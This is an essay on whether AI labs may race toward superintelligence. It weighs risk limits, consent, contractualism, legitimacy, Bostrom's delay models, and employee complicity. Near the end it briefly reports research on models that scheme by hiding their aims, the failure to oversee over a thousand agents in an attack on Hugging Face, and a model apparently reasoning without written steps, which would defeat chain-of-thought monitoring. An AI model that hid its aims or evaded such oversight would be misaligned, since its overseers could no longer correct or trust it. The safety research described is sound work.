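Under the final version of Hansson's proposal, anyone who wants to put Ms. Smith at risk has to justify exposing her in particular, and showing that the risk is worth taking overall isn't enough. Decker claims that once people argue about which numbers to believe, they have already accepted that only consequences matter. Hansson's proposal answers him well, because it takes account of probabilities and benefits but also requires fairness to each person.

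### Why building superintelligence isn't like driving

One difference is the size of the risk. Hansson reports that the limits people most often propose for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that these limits only describe what people tend to accept. A 10% risk is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000, a 1% risk is a hundred times higher, and the superforecasters' estimate of a few tenths of a percent is dozens of times higher. Aviation regulators in America and Europe are stricter still. They ask makers of large airliners to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a plane would have to fly nonstop for about 12,000 years before it had a 10% chance of such a failure.

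Driving is more dangerous than these limits suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in a town of a million drives, and that one driver in a hundred kills a stranger at some point in her life. Each driver then gives each resident a 1 in 100 million chance of being killed, and all the drivers together give each resident a 1% chance. A 10% risk from AI would be ten times as large as the risk from all the town's traffic, but a 1% risk would only equal it. Critics who put the risk at 1% therefore can't rely on its size alone.

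They can point to reciprocity instead. Nozick reports a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. We let each other drive past our houses, for example. But a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the head of an AI company. The company could answer that exchanges needn't be like for like, as with Hansson's two factories, and that the farmer may get a cure for malaria in return. That would be a good answer if he belonged to an arrangement that guaranteed him a fair share of the benefits, but at present he bears the whole risk and can only hope for the cure.

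People who cause harm in everyday life can also usually pay for it. Endörfer, who writes on compensation for everyday risks, thinks that simply prohibiting risky everyday activities would be extremely costly and implausible, and that requiring compensation for the harms is likely to be a very important part of any compromise. Nozick considers having people who take risks compensate either those they actually harm or everyone they put at risk. Nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction, so a lab would have to compensate everyone in advance. If we price a life at only $100,000, a 10% risk comes to $10,000 for each person, or $82 trillion in all, which is far more than any company has. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a general rule that would settle the matter: it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what one could realistically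 repair.

Finally, drivers need a licence and insurance, and a court can take the licence away. Nozick observes that a society might allow mining and trains but ban compulsory Russian roulette that is equally safe for a passer-by, because it has decided that mining and trains are valuable enough. Somebody has to be entitled to make that decision, but no public body has to approve a plan to build superintelligence before a company can go ahead. *The Race to AGI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and claims that no institutions have authority over frontier AI research. That is too strong, since the European Union has had a law on AI since 2024.

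Decker also replies that people would say yes. He believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. Perhaps many would, but he doesn't say how large a risk they would accept, and no lab can promise immortality. His prediction is also a reason to ask people, just as a surgeon who is sure her patient would agree still has to ask him.

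The consent argument can't reasonably demand that all 8.2 billion people agree, though. Hansson points out that if each of us had a veto over every risk, we would block one another's cars and coal fires and end up in a "society of stalemates". The most defensible version of the argument instead requires a fair system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage, and the race isn't yet part of such a system.

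### What each person could object to

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around the idea that we must be able to justify our acts to each person. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains how it works. We compare the principles that people might live by, and each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her. She can't object on behalf of a crowd, or for the sake of humanity's future. If a principle burdens her more than some alternative would burden anybody, she can reasonably reject it. This is the core of contractualism, and critics can apply it to the labs:

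1. An act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it.
2. A person can reasonably reject a principle that burdens her more than some alternative would burden anybody.
3. A principle that lets companies build superintelligence now gives each person a 10% chance of dying from it.
4. A principle that makes them wait until it is safer would burden nobody as much.
5. So building superintelligence now is wrong.

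A chance of death is an odd burden because the person will probably not die, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh it. On the ex ante view, people judge a principle by their prospects beforehand, so they discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. On the ex post view, they judge the principle by how things turn out, so anyone who is harmed can object with the full weight of the harm.

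Johann Frick invented a case that shows how the ex ante and ex post views differ. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. Beforehand, the risky vaccine is the better prospect for every child, so the ex ante view favours it. Afterwards, about a thousand children are dead, and each of them has a worse complaint than any child would have about a paralysed leg, so the ex post view seems to forbid it. Suikkanen agrees with Frick that it is wrong to forbid the risky vaccine.

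The ex ante view has problems too. Suppose a rule forced a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each of us would be unlikely to be picked and likely to benefit from the discoveries, so on this view nobody could object beforehand. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of rules like this, although he has since come to accept it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should reject it and judge by outcomes instead.

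Frick assumes that each child's luck is independent of the others', which makes some deaths practically certain. Superintelligence would be different, because everyone would live or die together. Suppose instead that the second vaccine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that kills all million children, and otherwise harms none. Each child's prospects and the expected toll of 1,000 deaths are the same as before. Anyone who judges by prospects beforehand has to treat the two risky vaccines alike.

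Judging by outcomes gives a stranger result, since the all-or-nothing vaccine may be easier to justify than the one that will almost certainly kill about a thousand children. One argument for this ex post view is that when somebody is certain to lose, we shouldn't discount his complaint just because we don't know who he is. In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example, a hundred labourers are about to till a field with one unexploded mine, and one of them will certainly be hurt. But with the all-or-nothing vaccine nobody is certain to lose, and most likely there will be no victims at all. Even if the vaccine does have the flaw, contractualists don't add complaints together, so the deaths of a million children would be no stronger an objection than the death of one.

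Most people would probably think extinction especially terrible because nobody would be left. Contractualists can't explain this view well, because their theory excludes objections based on numbers or on the future of humanity. A critic who thinks this is the most important part of the danger should rely on the expected-harm argument instead.

Under contractualism, each person still has a complaint. Suppose a healthy ten-year-old can expect another seventy years. With a 10% risk of extinction, she loses 0.10 × 70 = 7 expected years, leaving aside anything she might gain from AI. Frick's children would accept a risk of death because the alternative was certain paralysis. She faces nothing comparable if the labs wait, but some people do. A man with cancer may have no hope except a treatment that only superintelligence could find in time. Suppose he loses a 20% chance of ten more years by waiting,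 or 2 expected years. Her complaint is stronger, so the labs should wait. If the risk of extinction is 1%, however, she loses only 0.7 expected years, and his complaint is stronger. All these numbers are invented, and the answer could change again if superintelligence could give people centuries of extra life.

Suikkanen defends a compromise view that people may object to both the harms that occur and the risks they had to live under. On that view, everyone who lives through the race has some complaint, even if it ends well. The complaint may be weak, but the labs would have to show that every alternative was worse for somebody.

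*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that people should discount their complaints by the objective risk, not by our uncertainty. A fair coin has an objective 50% chance of landing heads, but the 10% in this debate largely reflects our ignorance. Today's methods for controlling AI may be bound to fail with superintelligence, or bound to work, and nobody knows which. If they are bound to fail, the objective risk is close to 100% and people's complaints deserve hardly any discount. Since we don't know, we can't say how strong the complaints are, which makes this version of contractualism hard to use here.

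### Whose decision it is

Suppose a village treasurer correctly works out that the odds on a horse are in his favour, and bets all the village's savings on it. The horse wins and everybody is richer. He has still wronged the villagers, because it wasn't his money to bet. Some people make the same objection to the labs.

1. Only people who answer to the public may take a decision that puts everyone's life at stake.
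2. Building superintelligence is such a decision.
3. The labs' leaders don't answer to the public for it.
4. So they do wrong by taking it, even if it is a good bet.

A critic can accept this argument without sharing the builders' fears. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry in his flat and says that his latest experiment might help cure cancer or might blow up the building. The essay expresses doubt that AI will kill everyone, but argues that Tom's statement is enough to justify calling the police, whether or not it is true. That seems right, though calling the police doesn't establish that Tom has done wrong. In the story, the police search the flat and investigate before they take away the equipment. The example supports an outside check by someone with the power to stop the work, which the legitimacy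 argument also calls for.

Critics on LessWrong have made a much more modest demand, that anyone who grows enormously rich by building machines he thinks might kill everyone should at least debate a serious critic in public, such as Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio. They say the labs' leaders answer to nobody. Defenders of the labs reply that their researchers already respond to technical criticism, often on LessWrong itself, and that an argument is no better when a chief executive repeats it. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the safety plans are sound, but the critics want the leaders to account for their own decisions, which junior researchers can't do for them.

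Defenders also say that the leaders are already accountable, because they and their families would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. That gives them a powerful motive to be careful, but it doesn't make them answerable to anyone. A drunk coach driver risks his own life along with his passengers', and we still don't let him decide whether he is fit to drive. Critics add that high stakes and rewards make people better at persuading themselves that what they want to do is safe.

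A public debate would not be enough to make the decision legitimate, though. As one defender pointed out, a chief executive could lose the debate and continue the work anyway. Letting people judge his reasons is valuable, but premise 1 requires that someone outside the company be able to refuse.

A lab may answer that governments can already refuse, since it operates within the law and legislators could stop it. This argument has some force in a democracy, where voters can punish politicians who ignore a danger. But a legislature that has never considered whether to allow superintelligence hasn't approved it. And though most of the leading labs are American and Congress could give them permission on behalf of its own voters, it has no mandate from the other 96% or so of the people whose lives are at stake.

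It is much harder to say who would have the authority. If all 8.2 billion people had to agree, we would be back to Hansson's stalemates, and nobody could legitimately decide anything of this size. Even a worldwide ban would be illegitimate, since it also decides for everyone and might take away the last chance of the man with cancer. It is more reasonable to demand that many governments agree to set up a body with access to the labs' evidence and the power to say no. If that body approved the gamble, critics who thought the decision reckless could no longer object that nobody had the authority to make it, and would have to go back to arguing about harm and fairness.

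### If the risk is 1%

The legitimacy argument holds even if the risk is only 1%, because a private company has no more right to take a 1% chance with everyone's life than a 10% chance. The argument would fail only if the risk were so small that we routinely let companies impose it without asking anyone. Going by the limits Hansson reports, that threshold would be somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

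The consent argument also still holds, but critics have to make it more carefully, because they can no longer say that AI is more dangerous than all the traffic in my imaginary town. They can still say that drivers share the risk with one another, pay for the harm they do and obey rules that others can enforce, while the labs have offered nobody comparable terms. If a lab did offer such terms, a 1% risk might be acceptable, though a 10% risk would not be.

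If we count only people alive today, the expected-harm argument requires either a risk of about 10% or more, or a safer way to get the same benefits. People who also count future generations can make the argument at a risk of 1% or far less, though mainly as an argument against haste.

The contractualist argument probably works only if the risk is closer to 10%, at least when we judge by each person's prospects beforehand. With the invented numbers above, the child's complaint outweighs the patient's only when the risk exceeds about 3%. The exact figure means little, but anyone who uses this argument has to compare what the people with most to gain from AI would lose by waiting with what everyone else would lose by going ahead.

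## The case for building it anyway

Someone can defend the labs without claiming the risk is small. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, lists three reasons companies that fear extinction keep building AI. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, they think nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it first, and they believe someone less responsible would get there if they slowed down. A fourth defence, that somebody else will do the work if I refuse, is much older than AI, and people have used it to justify all kinds of harmful work.

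### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would soon prevent nearly all such deaths, and that only people alive today count. Then 0.75% of humanity would die during a year's delay, so the delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A lab that could bring the risk down from 10% to 8% by waiting a year should wait, because that would save 164 million expected lives, more than the 62 million lost during the delay. If waiting would only bring the risk down to 9.5%, the lab should go ahead.

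When the risk is high, a smaller reduction in it is enough to justify a year's delay, because somebody who dies during the delay might not have survived the launch either. At a 50% risk, she loses only a 50% chance of rescue, so cutting the risk by about 0.4 percentage points would justify the delay.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book did much to spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity, has built a series of models of this trade-off. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die soon without it. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

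His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

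Bostrom then asks how long to wait before launching, since the options aren't limited to now and never. His model assumes that people keep dying at a constant rate while safety research cuts the risk from launching by a fixed proportion each year. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best delay in the model is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years, and if it starts at 5%, it is best to launch at once. Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

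Bostrom's recommended delay depends heavily on a simplifying assumption that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But only about 0.75% of people currently die each year, since most of the world is young and most deaths come late in life. Using 0.75% in his formula, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the delay from eight months to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

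Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable enough to launch, then pause for months or a few years to make it safe. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous.

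### The old man and the child

In Bostrom's comparison, one patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, but real people differ in how long they can wait. Suppose the risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth every year, reaching 3.5% in ten years. A healthy ten-year-old will almost certainly live that long, so waiting raises her chance of surviving the launch from 90% to about 96%. A man of eighty has perhaps an even chance of living another ten years, so waiting cuts his chance of reaching the new medicine from 90% to 48%.

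Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

This is awkward for the contractualist argument against the labs, which depends on who has the strongest complaint. In the earlier example, a child's complaint about a 10% risk outweighed that of a cancer patient who might gain ten years. If success would give the old man centuries, he loses far more if the labs wait than the child loses if they go ahead. But that depends on medicine that doesn't exist and might not arrive in time for him even if superintelligence did what its makers wanted. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative, though nobody has any evidence about what a superintelligence could do for an eighty-year-old.

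The patient in Bostrom's comparison also agrees to the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that builders should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Decker guessed nearly the opposite about immortality, and neither man offers a survey. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. That is fair, but it means that a company can't treat his calculations as permission to build, though the public could use them in deciding whether to give it.

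### Counting only the living

Bostrom's models give no weight to anyone not yet born. In the comments on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this assumption "deeply sociopathic". He argued that under it, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, since they too were all going to die. Had they done so, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

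Bostrom replied that he endorses the assumption only as one part of a more plausible ethical view. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people centuries away. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He imagined a case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life. He thinks almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though nobody now alive would die sooner. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, asked in the simplest terms, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka's example is still a strong objection to settling the question by calculating life expectancy alone.

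Applying this calculation repeatedly gives alarming results. If people accept a 1% chance of extinction every time it saves a year, the probability of extinction after a hundred such bets is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A defender can reply that superintelligence is a single bet. Once it has cured ageing, few further gambles of this kind would be worth taking, and anyone who wants as many living people as possible to reach a great age would have strong reason to stop.

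That seems right, but many small decisions not to wait can still add up within one launch. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work lowers it by half a point a year. No single year of waiting passes the test, so under the rule we would launch now at 20% risk, even though forty years of work would have removed the danger. Most of today's adults would be dead by then, so the rule does benefit the people it covers, but anyone who also considered the children born during those forty years would wait.

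Even the narrow calculation doesn't support the race as it stands. Some people who are very worried about AI argue that it justifies spending heavily on safety, which needn't slow AI development much. They think it probably also justifies waiting about ten years before building anything vastly more capable than people. During that wait, tightly controlled AI at roughly the level of the best human experts could help cure diseases, which would reduce the harm done by the delay. One of them estimated about a 7% chance that the world will be as careful as the calculation justifies. If they are right, a lab can't use the daily death toll to excuse skipping precautions that take weeks.

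Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer. He says that if people became safe both individually and as a civilisation, even someone who considered only people alive today should prefer a much slower and more cautious pace.

### Whether the future would be lost

For someone who counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

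Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, while everything else has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of work reduces AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. That means launching after about 22 years, when the risk is down to about 1%. Someone who counts only people alive today and uses the 0.75-point rule would launch after three years, at a risk of about 7%.

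One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum denies that people who care about the long-term future should want to delay AI. The usual argument for delay is that extinction would destroy an enormous future. He thinks this is true of an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but a misaligned AI would survive and might build a vast civilisation. A strict utilitarian cares how much well-being there is, not which species has it. He concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species. Without that preference, he says, the interests of people now alive matter most, and they have good reason to hurry if the risk is below about 15%.

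He grants that a utilitarian could justify delay by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious, or would pursue worse goals than people do, but he says advocates of delay rarely make that case. When a commenter objected that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours, he answered that the opposite claim is also uncertain and that we should suspend judgment.

However, suspending judgment about whether the successors would feel anything is a reason to wait. Launching now might permanently replace people with machines that experience nothing. A few decades of research might settle the question, and waiting that long would lose little of the long future's value. So a utilitarian who counts the long future can favour delay without caring about species.

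The argument also doesn't affect most of the moral case against the labs, because the objections based on consent, on what each person could reject and on who may decide aren't utilitarian. If someone objects that a company has no right to gamble with her life, the possibility that the AI that kills her might enjoy its existence doesn't refute her objection. The forum writer himself thinks extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive when it happened.

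### A careful company in a careless race

Many defenders of a particular lab agree that superintelligence is coming too fast. They say it is coming anyway, and that it is better to have a careful company in the lead than a careless one.

Suppose two careless labs are racing, and whichever finishes first has a 30% chance of killing everyone. A careful company joins them, with a one-in-three chance of finishing first and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. The total risk falls from 30% to ⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30% = 25%, which means 410 million fewer expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion.

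But a third competitor may make the other two hurry. Suppose all three cut their testing short, which raises each lab's risk by two-fifths, to 21% for the careful company and 42% for the others. The total risk is then ⅓ × 21% + ⅔ × 42% = 35%. The company is still twice as safe as its rivals, but its joining the race has added 410 million expected deaths. With these invented figures, the company lowers the total risk only if its presence raises each lab's risk by less than a fifth.

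To defend itself, a company therefore has to show that it takes more care than the others and estimate how much its presence speeds them up. That estimate is difficult because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without it. Its presence may also help, since it can publish its safety methods, tell governments what it has seen and give worried researchers somewhere to work. Being ahead is useful only if the company is willing to give up its lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to slow down and take extra precautions until a competitor catches up, because this needs no treaty and ends on its own. He adds that nobody can say who is ahead at present, and that any lead is a few months.

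Some people inside the labs admit this is uncertain. One Anthropic employee who does capabilities work has written that the work probably lowers the risk of extinction, but that there is about a 25% chance it is a horrible mistake. At those odds, the expected good outweighs the expected harm only if a mistake would do less than three times as much harm as success would do good.

### What OpenAI thought its rivals had

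A lab that misjudges its competitors will also misjudge how much its own work speeds them up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says he heard from a credible source that this happened at OpenAI with o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. In his account, OpenAI had held back the improvements for some time, and when it released the model, its employees believed that other leading labs had already worked out similar methods. The others were well behind, and the release helped them far more than OpenAI expected. Greenblatt thinks there was one more case like this, at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

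This account is second-hand, from a source he doesn't name, and one or two errors can't show how often labs misjudge their rivals. But the mistake is easy to make, because labs keep their best methods secret. Employees have to guess what their rivals can do, and may be tempted to assume that a clever competitor has had the same idea. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project likewise overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb.

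Greenblatt concludes that lab employees may be very bad at judging other companies, and may believe they are in a close race when they aren't. He also noticed that secrecy worked surprisingly well, even though journalists had reported on OpenAI's project. Both points weaken the claim that holding back achieves nothing because everyone else is about to build the same thing. A company that believes its rivals are three months behind will see little use in a six-month delay. If they are really a year behind, it could delay six months and still be ahead.

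### Whether a lower total makes it permissible

Suppose the careful company is right that the risk is 25% if it takes part and 30% if it doesn't. Many people would still hesitate to say that the company is morally allowed to build something that could kill everyone.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain tells a visitor, Jim, that if Jim shoots one of them, the rest can go. Otherwise, the captain will kill all twenty. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, uses this case to explain the philosopher Jonathan Glover's view that only the consequences of an act matter. On that view, Jim should shoot. Williams thought this leaves out the important fact that Jim would be the one doing the killing. Glover discusses a similar idea, the Solzhenitsyn principle, named after the Russian novelist's remark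 that lies may come into the world, but not through him.

In the race example, 20 percentage points of danger (two-thirds of 30%) would come from the rivals' systems and 5 from the company's own. The company would have reduced the danger from its rivals by 10 points and added 5 of its own. Someone who accepts the Solzhenitsyn principle will say that the company is not permitted to add even those 5.

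That verdict seems too strict here. We usually object to killing one person to save others because the one who dies is not among those who gain. But the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway. Similarly, everybody on Earth has better prospects with a 25% risk than with a 30% risk. If the company could honestly explain the choice to any one of them, that person ought to want it to join the race. This is a good answer to people who object only to what the company does to their own chances.

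It doesn't answer everyone, because Jim can only shoot or refuse, while a rich company has many options. Such a company could join the race and also publicly offer to stop whenever the others do. Suppose this offer has a one-in-five chance of producing an agreement that cuts the risk to 5%, and otherwise leaves it at 25%. The total risk would then be ⅕ × 5% + ⅘ × 25% = 21%. A company that joined without making the offer would have chosen the greater evil, even though 25% is better than 30%. Several labs have recently paused some of their work or called for a slower pace, and how much credit they deserve depends partly on whether they did what was needed to get the others to do the same.

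Not every racer can use this defence, either. The founders in Alberto's history each set out to stop an earlier company from winning, but they can't all be the most careful. If the defence works for the most careful lab, it condemns the others, because the danger they pose is what justifies that lab's presence in the race.

### If I don't, somebody else will

Some people defend their part in the race by saying that they make no difference, without claiming to make it safer. Glover took up this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, and his example fits the labs closely. A scientist who improves chemical and biological weapons admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will (Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation).

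People often confuse this excuse with the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover answers that claim with a story about a hundred villagers who each have a hundred beans for lunch. If a hundred bandits each steal one villager's plate, each bandit has taken one lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager could notice the loss of any single bean, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is still one lunch.

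Suppose 5,000 researchers, by hurrying, add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. One researcher's share is 0.002 points, or 164,000 expected deaths. Dismissing that share as negligible would be what Glover calls a size illusion, in which a contribution looks trivial because we compare it with the whole problem and forget how much it matters to the people it affects. The number of expected deaths is the same if most of the researchers make no difference and there is only a 1 in 5,000 chance that her work causes the whole increase.

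The story of the beans does not refute the weapons scientist's excuse, because no other bandit was waiting to take whatever the first one left. A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) even gives the excuse some support. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can raise the lift that will save them. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people. If I go, a fifth person will take my place at the lift. I should save the ten, because the miners will live whatever I do. Crediting each of the four with 25 lives would imply that I should stay, but Parfit called it a mistake in moral mathematics to treat each person's effect as her share of the total. By the same reasoning, a researcher whom the lab would immediately replace with someone equally good is not responsible for adding 164,000 expected deaths.

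Parfit did not want to excuse everyone who could be replaced. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman has made a difference. Parfit said they act wrongly because together they kill him, and that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each single act. He later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says he was wrong to call this a mistake and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Philosophers still disagree. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson thinks consequentialists make no error by looking at single acts, while Ben Eggleston thinks they do, but that Parfit could say so only by accepting that merely taking part can matter morally.

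The draft starts by distinguishing objective from subjective rightness, which is roughly the difference between being wrong on the facts and being wrong on the evidence. This suggests a way to condemn each gunman individually, because neither can be sure that the other won't miss. A researcher can't be sure about her replacement either. If the lab would hire somebody 95% as productive, her decision to stay accounts for 5% of the difference her work makes, or about 8,200 expected deaths on the figures above. Frontier labs compete hard for the best researchers, so the replacement for a very good one may be noticeably worse, or may come from a rival that then has to find a replacement too.

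A resignation can also have effects beyond the lost work. Glover calls these spirals, and gives the example of a declining party, where each voter who gives up on it makes the next more likely to do so. If one researcher's departure persuades two colleagues to reconsider, her effect may be larger than her share of the work. But if a junior engineer leaves quietly and someone equally able replaces her, her departure may have no effect. If only consequences matter, the excuse that someone else would do the work is valid in her case. Glover thought that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he worried that if everyone believed this, people would too easily persuade themselves that their own case qualified.

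A company can't claim both that its withdrawal would change nothing and that its presence makes everybody safer. It can say that others would match its models but not its care, but then its whole defence depends on that care, and the replaceability of its engineers adds nothing.

### Whether safety research needs the frontier

The remaining defence is that people can only learn to control dangerous AI by working with it. Down To Earth compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can only really test in space. OpenAI argues for releasing each model, learning from its problems and applying the lessons to the next. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the first truly powerful system exists, because researchers will be able to study it directly and use its abilities in their work.

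The attack on Hugging Face in July gives this view some support. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for an investigation, concluded that nobody has a good way to oversee the activity and aims of large groups of AI agents. More than a thousand agents had left transcripts far too long for people to read, and the AI tools his team used to analyse them were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Researchers could hardly have discovered this by studying one weak model at a time. But they learned it from an attack on a real company, and a lab could presumably have learned much of it in a sealed test.

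Safety researchers may need access to frontier models, but they don't necessarily have to work for the companies that build them. Greenblatt once became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same access to its models as an employee. He was studying whether a model might scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while hiding them from its makers. He had already done most of the project at Redwood, and expected the access to improve and simplify some experiments and make new ones possible. He thought the arrangement could be a very good template for safety research. But it requires labs to exist and to be willing to grant access, so it helps researchers who don't want to join a lab more than critics who want all labs to stop.

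Even if the research does need frontier models, it doesn't need them to improve quickly. Researchers get Bostrom's windfall only if the company pauses long enough for them to study what it has built. If it trains a more powerful system as soon as it can, methods that used to work may fail. One way to supervise current models is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, while earlier models could manage only basic word problems that way. He warns that some of the test problems may have been in the model's training data. But he thinks that if the results hold up and the next few generations make similar jumps, reading a model's reasoning will no longer be a meaningful way to oversee it.

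## What individual employees are responsible for

Suppose none of those defences works and the race is gravely wrong. Thousands of people work in it, and most have no say over how fast their company goes. An accountant at a lab can't be as guilty as its chief executive, but it is harder to explain why, or to say where a researcher falls between them.

### Many hands

Suppose a lab releases a model that does great harm. The researchers who trained it assumed the testers would catch anything dangerous. The testers had a week, found some worrying behaviour and wrote a long report. Their manager cut the report to two reassuring sentences, and the chief executive read those and approved the release. Each of them can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Writing about governments in 1980, he observed that when many officials contribute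 to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson wanted to keep judging individuals by what each one contributed and by what they knew or should have known. He rejected the two easiest alternatives. Always blaming the person at the top would blame a chief executive who may have had no way of knowing that the summary was false, and would let off the manager who wrote it. Blaming the organisation as a whole would mean that nobody in it has to answer for anything. In my example the manager is most at fault, but the testers are also at fault if they knew that a week was too short and told nobody, and so is the chief executive if he set the deadline.

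### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds the airmen individually accountable, because each one meant to do his part in the joint attack. On this view, a researcher can't escape responsibility by showing that the lab would have replaced her.

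Kutz's principle applies even to a cook at the airbase, since he also means to do his part, so we need a way to judge how much less he is to blame than the man who released the bombs. Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, offer one in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their cases is the aid effort in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994. Men who had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and profited from the food aid agencies brought in. The aid workers hated what these men had done but knew they were helping them.

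Lepora and Goodin suggest, roughly, that blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). Badness is how serious the main wrong is, and contribution is how much the helper's act adds to it. Responsibility depends on whether she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her more blameworthy, but she can be complicit without it, as the aid workers were. Nobody can really measure these quantities, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how they interact. For example, if she had no choice, or no way of knowing, her responsibility is zero and so is her blame.

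They also think complicity can be the right choice overall. An aid worker might decide that feeding hungry children was worth the help it gave to murderers. She would still bear some responsibility for that help, and would have a reason to look for ways of feeding the children that helped the murderers less. A lab employee who thinks her work does more good than harm could likewise believe she is making the right choice without denying that she is complicit.

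### Four jobs at a lab

The purpose that matters here is to reach superintelligence before the other companies, despite the danger. Nobody at a lab is known to want extinction.

A chief executive sets the pace, raises the money and decides what to release. Several have also publicly acknowledged the danger. If the race is wrong, then, a chief executive is one of the people committing the wrong rather than just helping with it. He might answer that his investors would replace him if he slowed down. This excuse is better at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the board. Drake Thomas, an employee who obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware, reads it as letting shareholders override the trust only with 85% of the voting stock, or with the agreement of the founders and two groups of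 investors. He warns that such documents are hard to interpret.

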